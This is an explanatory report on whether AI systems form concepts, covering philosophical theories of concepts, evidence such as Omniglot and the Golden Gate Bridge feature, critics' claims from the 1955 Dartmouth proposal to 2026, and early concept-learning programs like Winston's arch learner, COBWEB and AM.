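# Progress in AI Concept Formation, and Whether It Will Accelerate

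## What it means for a machine to form a concept

A learner forms a concept when it creates a category or idea that it did not have before and that nobody supplied. Children and scientists both do this. Concept formation has been an aim of artificial intelligence (AI) research since the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Researchers have complained ever since that machines compute well but handle concepts badly, and some have expected a breakthrough once enough people took an interest in the problem. How far the complaint was right, whether it still holds at the end of 2026, and whether progress will accelerate all depend on what counts as a concept, and people on opposite sides of the argument have often meant different things by the word.

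*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) uses the word "bridge" to show the difference between labeling an object and having a concept of it. Computer vision systems could already label a photograph of the Golden Gate as "a bridge". People also speak of the bridge of a nose or of a song, of bridging the gender gap, and of a bridge loan (short-term money to use until longer-term funding arrives). They know what would happen to a car that drove across a raised drawbridge, and they can make a bridge from a couch to a coffee table by putting a leg up. Mitchell concluded that the AI systems of the time almost entirely lacked humanlike concepts. Newer systems have long since replaced those, so her conclusion is dated, but the example is still useful.

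### Four theories of what a concept is

In this report, a concept is a representation (an internal state that stands for something) that a mind or machine uses to group things and make inferences about them, including in unfamiliar cases. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how such representations work, and what a machine would have to do to form a concept depends on which account is right.

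The oldest answer is that a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that everything in the category meets and nothing outside it does. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man. A machine would then need the list and a way to check each condition, which is simple to program if someone can write the list, but usually nobody can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), revised in 2019, notes that philosophers have written dozens of papers trying to define "knowledge" without agreeing on a definition. Definitions also don't explain why people consider apples more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to classify them as fruit.

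Prototype theory, which handles the apple and the plum, treats a concept as a summary of typical features. A thing belongs if it has enough of them. A machine would have to extract the features from examples, weight them and measure how well a new case fits. In exemplar theory, the learner stores individual examples, such as particular bridges, and compares each new object with them, so a machine needs a large memory and a good measure of similarity. Both approaches depend on how similarity is measured, and visual similarity would not connect a bridge loan to physical bridges. Similarity also gives the wrong answer in cases where people stop to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even children say a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog.

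That judgement seems to draw on beliefs about what makes an animal the kind of animal it is. The "theory theory" builds on this by holding that a concept gets its content from its place in a body of beliefs about how things work. For "bridge", these would include beliefs about gaps, crossings, loads and what happens when a span collapses. A machine would need something like a causal model of the subject, from which it could work out the drawbridge answer without having seen the question before. This account also best explains the bridge loan, because the explanatory part of the concept (two sides, a gap and a temporary way across) carries over from steel to money. On this account, though, it is hard to say how two people share a concept at all, since no two people hold quite the same beliefs.

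Some philosophers have concluded that a single concept has several kinds of structure, with a prototype used for quick sorting and something like a theory used for careful reasoning. This is a useful working assumption for judging machines, because a system could have an excellent prototype of a bridge without any of the other structure.

Abstraction means keeping what several cases share and dropping the details that differ. According to Mitchell, analogy drives abstraction by mapping the essence of one situation onto another, such as the river crossing onto the gender gap.

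### Computation, and machines that learn

Everything a computer does is computation in a broad sense, so the old contrast between computing and having concepts only makes sense if "computation" is used narrowly to mean arithmetic, search through many possibilities, and exact rule-following, all at high speed. A spreadsheet can calculate the interest on a bridge loan to the cent, but nothing in it bears on why the loan is called a "bridge". Chess programs were the leading example of search for decades. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) reports that Mitchell warned a workshop that year against assuming that a chess computer's intelligence lies on one continuous scale with a person's. Advances in one kind of intelligence might not carry over to the other.

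In a spreadsheet or a classic chess program, people write the rules. In machine learning, they supply examples, called training data, and the program adjusts itself to fit them, without anyone writing a definition of, say, a bridge. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that did much to revive the field, had 1,000 categories with about 1,200 examples of each, according to Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum's *The Omniglot challenge* (2019). The program is now usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training means repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how wrong the output is, and slightly adjusting the connection strengths to reduce the error.

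A language model is a neural network trained mostly on text, whose basic task is to predict the next word or piece of a word. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to produce long intermediate working before it answers. Either kind of model may run inside a harness, which is software that controls the model's input, memory and available actions. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. On any benchmark, a system may find a shortcut, a pattern that yields right answers without the concept the test was meant to measure.

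Since no one puts the concepts in, researchers have to look for them afterwards. *From Found to Designed* (2026) presents this as the main problem with language models and proposes building concepts into the design.

### Four abilities that come apart

The phrase "learning the concept of a bridge" can cover at least four things.

- Recognising instances of a given category. A network that has trained on a thousand labelled bridges labels another one correctly. Someone else decided what the category was.
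- Learning a category from few examples, or few-shot learning. Someone sees one picture of a transporter bridge, in which a hanging platform ferries cars over a river, and can then pick out others.
- Applying a concept in a distant setting, as with the bridge loan or a mediator who bridges a quarrel.
- Forming a new concept. Imagine people who know fallen logs, stepping stones and ropes, but have no idea that covers them all, and one of them comes up with "a way across".

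Only the last is concept formation in the strict sense. Working out which things fall under a category someone else has defined is concept learning, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

These abilities need not improve together, so a good score on one can't stand for the rest. The clearest evidence comes from Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets that Lake and colleagues released in 2015 with a challenge to build one program that could do five tasks. The program had to pick out another example of an unfamiliar character after seeing a single image of it, work out the pen strokes behind a character, draw new examples of it, invent characters that would suit a given alphabet, and invent characters freely. Three years later, the same researchers found notable progress on the first task and much less on the others, and no new program had attempted all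 five.

Their results also show that the one success depended heavily on the conditions. People had an error rate of at most 4.5% when picking out a character among others from the same alphabet. The researchers' program, which represents each character as a small program for moving a pen, had an error rate of 3.3%. A leading kind of neural network reached 4.0%, but only when the choices came from different alphabets and it had practised on 4,800 kinds of character. On the original version of the task, the network's error rate was 13.7% after practice on thirty alphabets and about 30% after practice on five. The researchers' program rose only to about 4% with five. Human judges could not tell the letters it invented for an unfamiliar alphabet from those people invented, while neural networks of the time often produced blurs.

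Lake and colleagues built both the contest and the program that did best in it, so their results should be read with some caution, but a later paper by other researchers points the same way. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) reports that neural networks had by then come close to the best possible score on recognising a character from one example, while attempts to build a single model that could both recognise and draw characters had still met with limited success. These results show that a model can be good at one of these abilities without being as good at the others. However, they cover only characters and are old by the standards of AI, so new tests are needed to tell whether this is true of current systems.

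The Omniglot figures also show why the phrase "few examples" needs qualifying. The network that needed one example of a new character had already trained on thousands of other characters, and a language model that picks up a rule from three examples in a user's question has already trained on a large share of the world's writing. Mitchell told Communications of the ACM in 2023 that "the essence of abstraction and analogy is few-shot learning", but a fair comparison of few-shot learners has to count their earlier training too.

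It has also become harder to test whether a system can apply a concept far from its original setting. "Bridge loan" was a fair challenge for a vision system in 2021, but a language model has been trained on many uses of the phrase and may simply have learned it as a second meaning of "bridge". *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* (October 2025) describes it as still an open question whether such success reflects a grasp of the metaphor or shallow rules of thumb. A better test would use an extension of "bridge" that nobody had written down.

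*How important is language for human-like intelligence* (Lupyan et al., 2026) argues that anyone who learns a language, whether a person or a machine, takes on abstractions that a culture has built up over generations. If this is right, a language model can have a good concept of a bridge without having formed it, just as most people learned the concept from their parents. Having an inherited concept is therefore not evidence about the ability to form new ones. Conceptual abilities also need not be acquired in a fixed order, since there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't arrive at a valuable new idea in mathematics and still miss a pun about bridges.

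### Inner models or outward abilities

People who agree on which ability is at issue can still disagree about whether a machine understands anything. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time, and gets 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. "Dr Benchmark" judges that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scores higher, while "Dr Decode" picks EQUATION because its internal workings capture how distance depends on time.

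Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal representations or procedures. Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the test includes times that aren't in the table, which LOOK-UP can't answer. The two would then agree that EQUATION does better, but Dr Benchmark would regard doing well across a wide enough range of cases as understanding itself, while Dr Decode would regard it as a symptom of understanding. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether concepts are representations in the head or abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw inferences about cats.

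The choice of account determines what a researcher should examine. On a model-based account, researchers should examine the network's internal activity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, found millions of "features" (patterns of internal activity that track something in the input), including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that this feature is something like a concept. The feature responded to the bridge in several languages, under different descriptions and in pictures. It reached its strongest activity only for that bridge, so it wasn't merely a detector of landmarks. It also affected the model's output. When the Anthropic researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum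 and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The last step matters most because a sceptic has a good reply to the other two. Any system that predicts text well must contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, but correlating with bridges is not enough to represent them. Showing that the feature drives the output answers part of this objection, but it doesn't answer the question of distance. Another feature in the same model, for transit infrastructure, responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. That is a fairly wide range, but all of these are ways of getting from one place to another, and none is as far from a physical bridge as a bridge loan is.

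On an ability-based account, we find out whether a machine has a concept by testing it, but it is hard to know which test is adequate. This is the old problem of the gap between performance, the score a system gets, and competence, the general ability the score is supposed to measure. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) traces the difficulty to an assumption behind exams, that whoever takes them will misunderstand things in the ways people do. A short exam works on people because they tend to make the same few kinds of mistakes. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a handful of questions will reveal the error. If a machine's misunderstandings don't follow human patterns, the same questions can miss them.

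They checked this with seven language models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They also gave wrong answers to a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example (the reported failure rate is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates can't be used to estimate those of December 2026. The argument about exams does not depend on the rates, though. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, the abstract of a talk from January 2026, also describes patterns of success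 and failure unlike those of any natural intelligence.

Some people think understanding requires more than either account includes, and Chen and colleagues list conscious experience and the right history of contact with the thing understood as two possible additions. Neither the Golden Gate feature nor any test score will convince someone who requires conscious experience. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that people have. It says language models are capable of a good deal of abstraction but lack experiential understanding. Claims about progress in AI are nearly always about functional understanding, the only one of the two that anybody knows how to measure.

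A claim about machine understanding also needs to specify which system it describes. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model on its own from the same model with tools, internet access or a person guiding it step by step, and whether the system understands can differ between these cases. If a model is tested inside an elaborate harness, its score measures the model and the harness together.

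## Claims from 1955 to 2023 that AI computed well but lacked concepts

For most of AI's history, nobody had a good test of whether a machine had concepts, so the case that machines lacked them rested largely on what researchers and critics wrote. The weight of each claim depends on which ability and which machines the writer meant, and on whether anything a machine did could have proved the writer wrong.

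### The Dartmouth summer

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues applied for funding for ten people to study artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, started from the conjecture that someone could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, "form abstractions and concepts", solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

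"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) said that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". It said a carefully selected group working together for one summer could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems it listed.

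Even in this short document, forming a concept could mean several things. In a paragraph on neural networks, they asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons to form concepts, and mentioned partial results. Elsewhere they proposed to describe ways for a machine to form abstractions from sensory data. In a paragraph on language, they suggested that forming a generalization consists of adding a new word and rules about what sentences containing it imply. This comes close to concept formation in the strict sense, but they admitted that nobody had stated the idea precisely or worked out an example.

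The forecast was for a single summer, and that summer produced little. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 of the $15,000 the group had asked for, that almost everyone who came stayed only briefly, and that there was "no real joint work". Only two projects had results from running programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned to play checkers. McCarthy called the direct scientific result "meager", and nothing he listed involved forming concepts. He was writing from memory, but if he remembered correctly, the summer is weak evidence of what a selected group could have done, because the group never really worked together.

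McCarthy still thought programming was the obstacle. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and thought existing computers could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. He allowed that the shortest path might include the million-fold increase in computing power that Moravec, a roboticist, wanted. Developers have since found that enlarging a language model and its training text improves it dramatically, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute notes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). That favours Moravec, though learning methods changed over the same decades and nobody has run a clean test of either view.

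### Hard problems and easy ones

*Concepts and Artificial Intelligence* (Papert, 1977) is closer to a boast about AI than a complaint about machines. Seymour Papert of MIT was replying to the psychologist Katherine Nelson, who had proposed an account of how children form concepts, and he was disappointed that she had ignored AI, a field "so involved with concepts". He thought people could say a lot about concepts but had very little idea what they were, as had been true of genes fifty years before, and he saw building a model as a way to find out.

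His example was a program by Patrick Winston that learned what an arch is from structures made of toy blocks. After seeing one arch, the program described it as three blocks, one resting on the other two. Winston then showed it a similar structure in which the two supports touched, and it wrongly accepted this as an arch. When he corrected it, the program compared the two descriptions, found the difference and added a condition that the supports must not touch. This is one of the four abilities, learning a category from a few examples, with a teacher who already has the category. Papert complained that tools for describing language had advanced further than tools for representing meaning, but he was talking about linguistics, and he expected AI to supply what was missing.

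The familiar complaint took shape in the 1980s, and at first it was more about everyday skills than concepts. In January 1981 the computer scientist Donald Knuth told a Stanford colleague, who was collecting opinions of AI for a talk, that he was intrigued that AI had succeeded at "essentially everything that requires 'thinking'" but had failed at most of what people and animals do "without thinking". The claim about AI's success was generous, since chess programs took several more years to reach grandmaster strength. The claim about its failures covers walking, seeing a face and following a conversation. These may have little in common, so no single result could have settled it.

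Knuth is one of the few people in this record who later reported a surprise. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) begins with "Shock! Shock!" because the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had just solved, for odd-numbered sizes, a problem he had been working on for several weeks, about routes through a network. He wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". The result doesn't count against his 1981 remark, because research mathematics was on the "thinking" side of his line, where he already believed machines did well.

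Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth four, came closest to drawing the contrast between computing and having concepts. His *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) called for programs that know "what numbers mean, instead of just being able to add and subtract them". He discussed STUDENT, a 1965 program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems written in ordinary English. It used a couple of hundred tricks, such as guessing that "is" means "equals". Given the phrase "Bill's father's uncle", it detected only that the words looked like "Bill's father".

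Minsky suspected that the meanings people understand might themselves be bags of tricks, like the ones STUDENT used. A person can recognise three things by counting them, by matching them one-to-one with a standard set of three, or by seeing a familiar shape, and can switch methods when one fails. On this view, STUDENT fell short because it had too few tricks and too few connections between them. Having a concept would then be a matter of degree, and one could test for it by blocking a system's usual method and seeing whether it finds another. Minsky also thought that too few researchers were working on programs that reason by analogy.

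In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes a project from the late 1960s in which he, Papert and their students connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer so that it could play with children's blocks. The work took years and hundreds of small programs, and it taught him how much goes into ordinary competence. Even the rule against taking a block out of the tower to build the tower higher, which seems too obvious to mention, was a problem. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", which would explain why researchers had misjudged the difficulty.

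People now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. The encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox* takes the paradox's usual wording from Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The article also quotes an earlier dissent from Newell (1982), who in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and recognition very hard.

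In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) observed that Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, while a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable. He explained the gap by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but people have reasoned abstractly for perhaps less than a hundred thousand, so people are not very good at it and machines catch up quickly. Extrapolating from the computing power he thought it would take to match the retina, he estimated that average computers of 1991 were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

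Moravec's argument is mostly about recognition and action, but one of his examples is about concepts. He wrote that a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. According to the theory theory of concepts, a program without such models lacks the concepts too.

Moravec gave numbers and dates, so his claims could be refuted in a way that Knuth's remark could not. He expected robots to have roughly a reptile's abilities between 2000 and 2010, to learn in the following decade, to simulate their surroundings in the 2020s, and to reason in the 2030s. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* (2024) reports that, about a decade earlier, neural networks had approached human ability at identifying images and converted speech to text about as well as most typists.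 The perceptual gap therefore shrank a great deal, at least for pictures and sound. Moravec would not have been surprised, because he had never presented the gap as permanent and expected computer hardware to match the human brain in less than fifty years.

### Smith on reckoning and judgment

By 2019 networks could label photographs and defeat champions at Go, so critics had less reason to fault AI's perception. Brian Cantwell Smith, who taught philosophy and computer science at the University of Toronto, argued instead that AI lacked judgment. *Reckoning and Judgment*, the summary of a talk on his 2019 book, distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculation at which computers excel, and Smith counted neural networks as reckoning along with the older rule-based programs. Judgment is dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".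 He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but saw nothing in AI "as currently conceived" that came near judgment.

Smith's claim is separate from the four abilities, because a machine could form a useful new category and still be committed to nothing. It is hard to think of a test result that would have changed his mind, since a system might give every right answer without caring whether it was right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review essay, calls his conception of judgment "highly idealized" but grants that it may be an appropriate standard for intelligence. Much human thinking would presumably fail that standard too. The claim is even harder to refute because it covers only AI "as currently conceived", and anyone who built a machine with judgment could be said to have conceived of AI differently.

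Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* places Smith's barrier in how algorithms engage with the world, which he thought more computing power would not change. McCarthy had also been sceptical of raw power in 1976, but he was waiting for better programs, while Smith ruled out every proposal made so far.

### Mitchell's diagnosis and how it changed

Mitchell has made the claim about concepts more directly than anyone else, and has repeated it as AI systems changed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, the slides of a 2019 talk, she calls forming and fluidly using concepts "the most important open problem in AI". She borrowed "barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1985 whether AI would ever crash through it.

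Mitchell questioned whether the neural networks of the 2010s could apply a concept to cases unlike the examples they had learned it from. An executive at Alibaba had welcomed the moment when "machines surpass humans in reading comprehension", and Mitchell contrasted such announcements with experiments in which researchers misled question-answering systems. Other researchers had altered stop signs so that a network read them as speed limits, or moved the paddle in the video game Breakout slightly higher than in the version a program had trained on. People, she noted, easily extend the concept of walking a dog to unusual cases, such as someone doing it from a car.

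The summary of another talk by Mitchell, the Fields Institute's *Prospects for AI Systems That Can Form Concepts and Abstractions*, describes the inability to form abstractions as "a primary source of brittleness", the tendency of a system to fail when conditions differ from its training. This claim is easier to test than the claim that machines lack concepts. It would be weakened if engineers made systems robust without improving their ability to form abstractions, or if a system abstracted well but remained brittle.

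Two years later, Mitchell wrote that no AI system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. She proposed ways of designing tests to make progress measurable, but didn't say what would count as close.

Then language models began to pass some tests of the kind she had used since the 1980s. In a 2023 interview with Communications of the ACM, she described giving GPT-3 letter-string puzzles, the domain of her program Copycat. It solved some of them. She said it had learned the idea of a successor, the next letter in the alphabet, which surprised her even though its grasp was "not perfect, not robust". She rejected the label "stochastic parrots", which some critics used for language models, and said she had seen evidence of GPT building "simple internal models of situations".

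That was a real concession, and it changed the complaint. By November, Mitchell (2023) was writing in *AI's challenge of understanding the world* that AI systems seemed to lack "rich internal models of the world", the kind that reflect causes and let people imagine what would have happened otherwise. A system can have simple models without having rich ones, so the two claims are consistent. But the disagreement now depended on the difference between "simple" and "rich", which neither term defines in a measurable way.

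In early 2024 she gave a firmer, testable standard, telling Science News that the core of understanding was "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". She and Martha Lewis of the University of Bristol had tried one such test by changing the order of the alphabet in the letter puzzles. People still did well, but every GPT model they tested did worse than it had with the ordinary alphabet.

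Her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review credits AI with far more than she had in 2023, including winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helping people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and improving weather prediction. She now rarely attributes AI's failures to a lack of concepts, her central theme for years. Instead she stresses "jagged intelligence", in which a system does one problem brilliantly and fails at another that looks similar to a person. She also doubts the tests, because models may have seen the questions in training and a high score doesn't show whether a small change of wording would have lowered it.

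She still holds one part of her 2023 view, that whatever internal models these systems have, if any, "are not like ours". This claim is weaker than her 2021 claim, since a machine could have good concepts that are unlike human ones. The rest of her 2023 view has become easier to test, because anyone can reword a question and count the failures.

Her evidence is older than the systems she was writing about. She cites a skin-cancer network from 2018 that relied on the rulers in photographs, GPT-4's scores on programming problems, and a study by Apple researchers, which she dates to 2025, in which models did much worse when a sum about picking kiwis mentioned that five were rather small. These examples show that such failures happened, but not how often the models of June 2026, let alone those of December, failed in the same way.

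### Moving the goalposts

Read in order, these statements leave critics open to the charge that they redefine understanding after each success so that machines never have it. Once machines could play chess, the hard part was seeing. Once they could label pictures, the hard part was transferring what they had learned, or judgment. Once a language model could do letter puzzles, the hard part was doing them with a scrambled alphabet.

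Papert made a version of the charge in the 1960s against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had compared AI to alchemy. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert wrote of "the steady encroachment of the computer" and accused humanities departments of hiring people to assure them it would stop short of whatever they considered "uniquely human".

The usual reply is that the test was weaker than people had believed. Mitchell told Communications of the ACM that before the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people "honestly believed" that chess required general intelligence, and "now we know that it does not". She made the same argument about language models, which in her view show that a machine can write humanlike text without understanding language.

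The arguments from Deep Blue and from language models both depend on the premise that the machine doesn't understand. Without that premise, the machine's success doesn't show that the task can be done without understanding. Hardly anyone disputed the premise for Deep Blue, because people knew that it worked largely by search, but researchers did dispute it for language models. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) itself describes a "heated debate" among researchers over whether such models understand language in any humanlike sense. Someone who thinks they do can take the same fluent text as evidence for the opposite view.

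The reply that "the test was too weak" works when somebody has found out how the machine passed. Otherwise it only restates the critic's view. Mitchell gives the example of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes. Neural networks had beaten the average person on it, but she found that they did so through shortcuts and after training on a large number of examples. Likewise, nobody needs a theory of understanding to see that a network that takes a ruler for a sign of cancer hasn't grasped what a tumour is.

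Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, denies in *Happy Groundhog Day, The AI Edition* that critics have changed their objection. He argues that models and measures keep changing while "the stumbling block remains the same", namely abstraction. He has a point, since the stop signs, the scrambled alphabet and the kiwis all involve a system that fails when someone changes a detail. But a model that handles most algebra and errs when a problem includes an irrelevant remark about fruit is far more capable than a program that fails when a game's paddle moves up, and critics who describe both failures in the same words will miss that progress.

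Optimists have been too quick to predict success and to credit machines with understanding. Mitchell's 2019 slides include Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky's 1967 forecast that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation. They also quote a Google executive who said the company's photo software was "actually understanding what's in the picture". Critics, for their part, may have been too quick to withdraw the word "understanding" after a success. Both sides could avoid the quarrel by saying beforehand which result would change their minds. Mitchell did something like this in 2023 when she predicted that GPT-type models would not soon solve the ARC puzzles.

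### How much the quotations can bear

People remember these statements partly because they are quotable, so the statements are a poor sample of opinion. "Easy things are hard" is easier to repeat than Papert's careful account of how a program revised its description of an arch, and researchers who thought concept formation was going well had less reason to write an essay about it. The Dartmouth group's new word with its rules of inference, Winston's arch, Moravec's bicycle and Mitchell's dog-walker also call on different abilities, so the quotations can't show how any one ability changed over seventy years.

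Many of the people who made these claims were also recommending their own line of work. Papert offered a program from his own university as a good example. Moravec, who ran a robotics laboratory, expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. Mitchell, who had worked on analogy since 1984, called it "an understudied area in AI that deserves more attention". People naturally work on what they think is missing, so this doesn't make any of them wrong. But admissions that went against a person's own position deserve extra weight, such as Mitchell's surprise that GPT-3 could solve her letter puzzles.

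## Programs built to form concepts, from the 1970s to 2015

While critics argued about whether machines could have concepts, a few researchers wrote programs specifically to learn, invent or extend concepts. These programs are better evidence than the quotations because other people could, in principle, check what they did. It is hard to tell how much of each result came from the program and how much from what its designer had built in.

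### Arches and near misses

The early programs came from the view that thinking works on symbolic descriptions, which record the parts of a thing and the relations between them. Minsky and Papert (1972) set out this view in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*. Their first example was a program that Thomas Evans wrote in 1964 to solve IQ-test puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these?" The program described figures A and C in terms such as "a square below a circle". It worked out what had to change in the description of A to make it fit B, applied the same change to the description of C, and looked for an answer that matched. If none clearly did, it started again with different descriptions.

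Evans's program did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests, but it could handle only this kind of puzzle and didn't improve with practice. Minsky and Papert also considered whether there might be too many ways to describe a figure. They concluded that "this is not really a serious problem", because it is hard to think of more than a few phrases like "inside of" and "bigger than". That may be true of figures in an IQ test, but choosing descriptions was the main difficulty for almost every program that followed.

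Patrick Winston's arch learner, which Papert later recommended to psychologists, used the same idea to learn a category. Winston's *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples* describes programs that build and manipulate abstract descriptions of scenes made from toy blocks.

1. The teacher shows two upright bricks with a third lying across them and says that this is an arch. The program records that the third brick rests on the other two, that the uprights stand apart, and that all three are bricks. It can't yet tell which of these facts matter.
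2. The teacher shows the same bricks with the third lying on the ground and says that this isn't an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds that the support is missing, and changes "rests on" to "must rest on".
3. The teacher pushes the uprights together and again says no. The program adds the condition that the uprights must not touch.
4. The teacher puts a wedge on top instead of a brick and says yes. The program loosens "brick" to the narrowest category in its list of shapes that includes both bricks and wedges.

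The second and third scenes are what Winston called near misses, examples that fail to be arches for a single reason. If a scene differed from an arch in two ways, the program could not determine which difference disqualified it. A good teacher therefore has to know what an arch is and have a fair idea of the program's current model of one.

The result was impressive for its time because the program needed only four scenes and produced a description anyone can read. But Winston had supplied the relations, the list of shapes, and a teacher who chose helpful examples in a helpful order. The description also left out what an arch is for, though most people would say an arch is something you can go through.

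### COBWEB, which had no teacher

Douglas Fisher's COBWEB (1987) forms its own categories. It is one of the conceptual clustering methods, which sort unlabelled things into groups and describe each group. COBWEB arranges its groups in a tree, with broad categories at the top and narrow ones below, and for each group it stores how many members have each property.

To choose between groupings it uses a measure called category utility, devised by the psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter:

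CU = (1/*n*) Σₖ P(*Cₖ*) [ Σᵢ Σⱼ P(*Aᵢ* = *Vᵢⱼ* | *Cₖ*)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(*Aᵢ* = *Vᵢⱼ*)² ]

Here *n* is the number of groups, *Cₖ* is one of the groups, *Aᵢ* is a property and *Vᵢⱼ* is one of its possible values. The squares come from imagining someone who guesses each property at random, guessing each value as often as it occurs. If three quarters of a group can fly, this person guesses "flies" three quarters of the time and is right with probability (¾)² + (¼)². The first double sum is therefore the average number of properties the person would guess correctly if told which group an animal belongs to, and the second is the average number without being told. Category utility is the improvement, averaged over the animals and divided by the number of groups.

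Take four animals.

| Animal | Flies | Has fur | Active at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | yes | no | no |
| Owl | yes | no | yes |
| Squirrel | no | yes | no |
| Badger | no | yes | yes |

Half the animals have each property, so someone guessing without knowing the groups gets an average of 1.5 out of 3 properties right. If COBWEB groups the robin with the owl and the squirrel with the badger, someone who knows an animal's group will always be right about flying and fur and right half the time about night activity, for an average of 2.5. The improvement is 1, and dividing by the two groups gives a category utility of 0.5. Sorting by day and night instead improves the guesses by only 0.5, for a score of 0.25. Giving every animal its own group makes guessing perfect, an improvement of 1.5, but dividing by four groups lowers the score to 0.375. COBWEB therefore selects the grouping we would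 call birds and mammals, although nobody gave it either category.

COBWEB takes in one object at a time. At each level of the tree, it calculates the score for adding the object to each existing group and for starting a new group. It also tries merging two groups or splitting one, which lets it fix some of the poor groupings caused by the order in which objects arrive. Suppose the next animal is a bat, which flies, has fur and is active at night. Putting it with either the birds or the mammals scores 0.353, while giving it a group of its own scores 0.347. If the table had a fourth column for whether the animal suckles its young, putting the bat with the mammals would score highest, at 0.593, compared with 0.460 for the birds and 0.507 for a separate group.

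Whether COBWEB classes a bat as a mammal depends on which facts about bats somebody decided to write down. In Fisher's best-known test, on records of diseased soybean plants, its groups were good enough to help diagnose new cases, but plant pathologists had already chosen which symptoms to record. COBWEB forms concepts in the strict sense, since it produces categories it wasn't given, but it can't come up with new properties.

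### AM, EURISKO and the trouble with Lisp

Douglas Lenat's AM, his doctoral project at Stanford, which appeared in 1976, went further because it could build new ideas from old ones and then use the new ones to build more. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, describes it as exploring elementary mathematics by defining new objects and operations, collecting data about them, and making conjectures that connect them.

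AM started with concepts from finite set theory and with 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what was worth trying. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and always worked on the highest-rated one. It then applied the heuristics relevant to that task, which could produce examples, a conjecture, a new concept or more tasks for the list.

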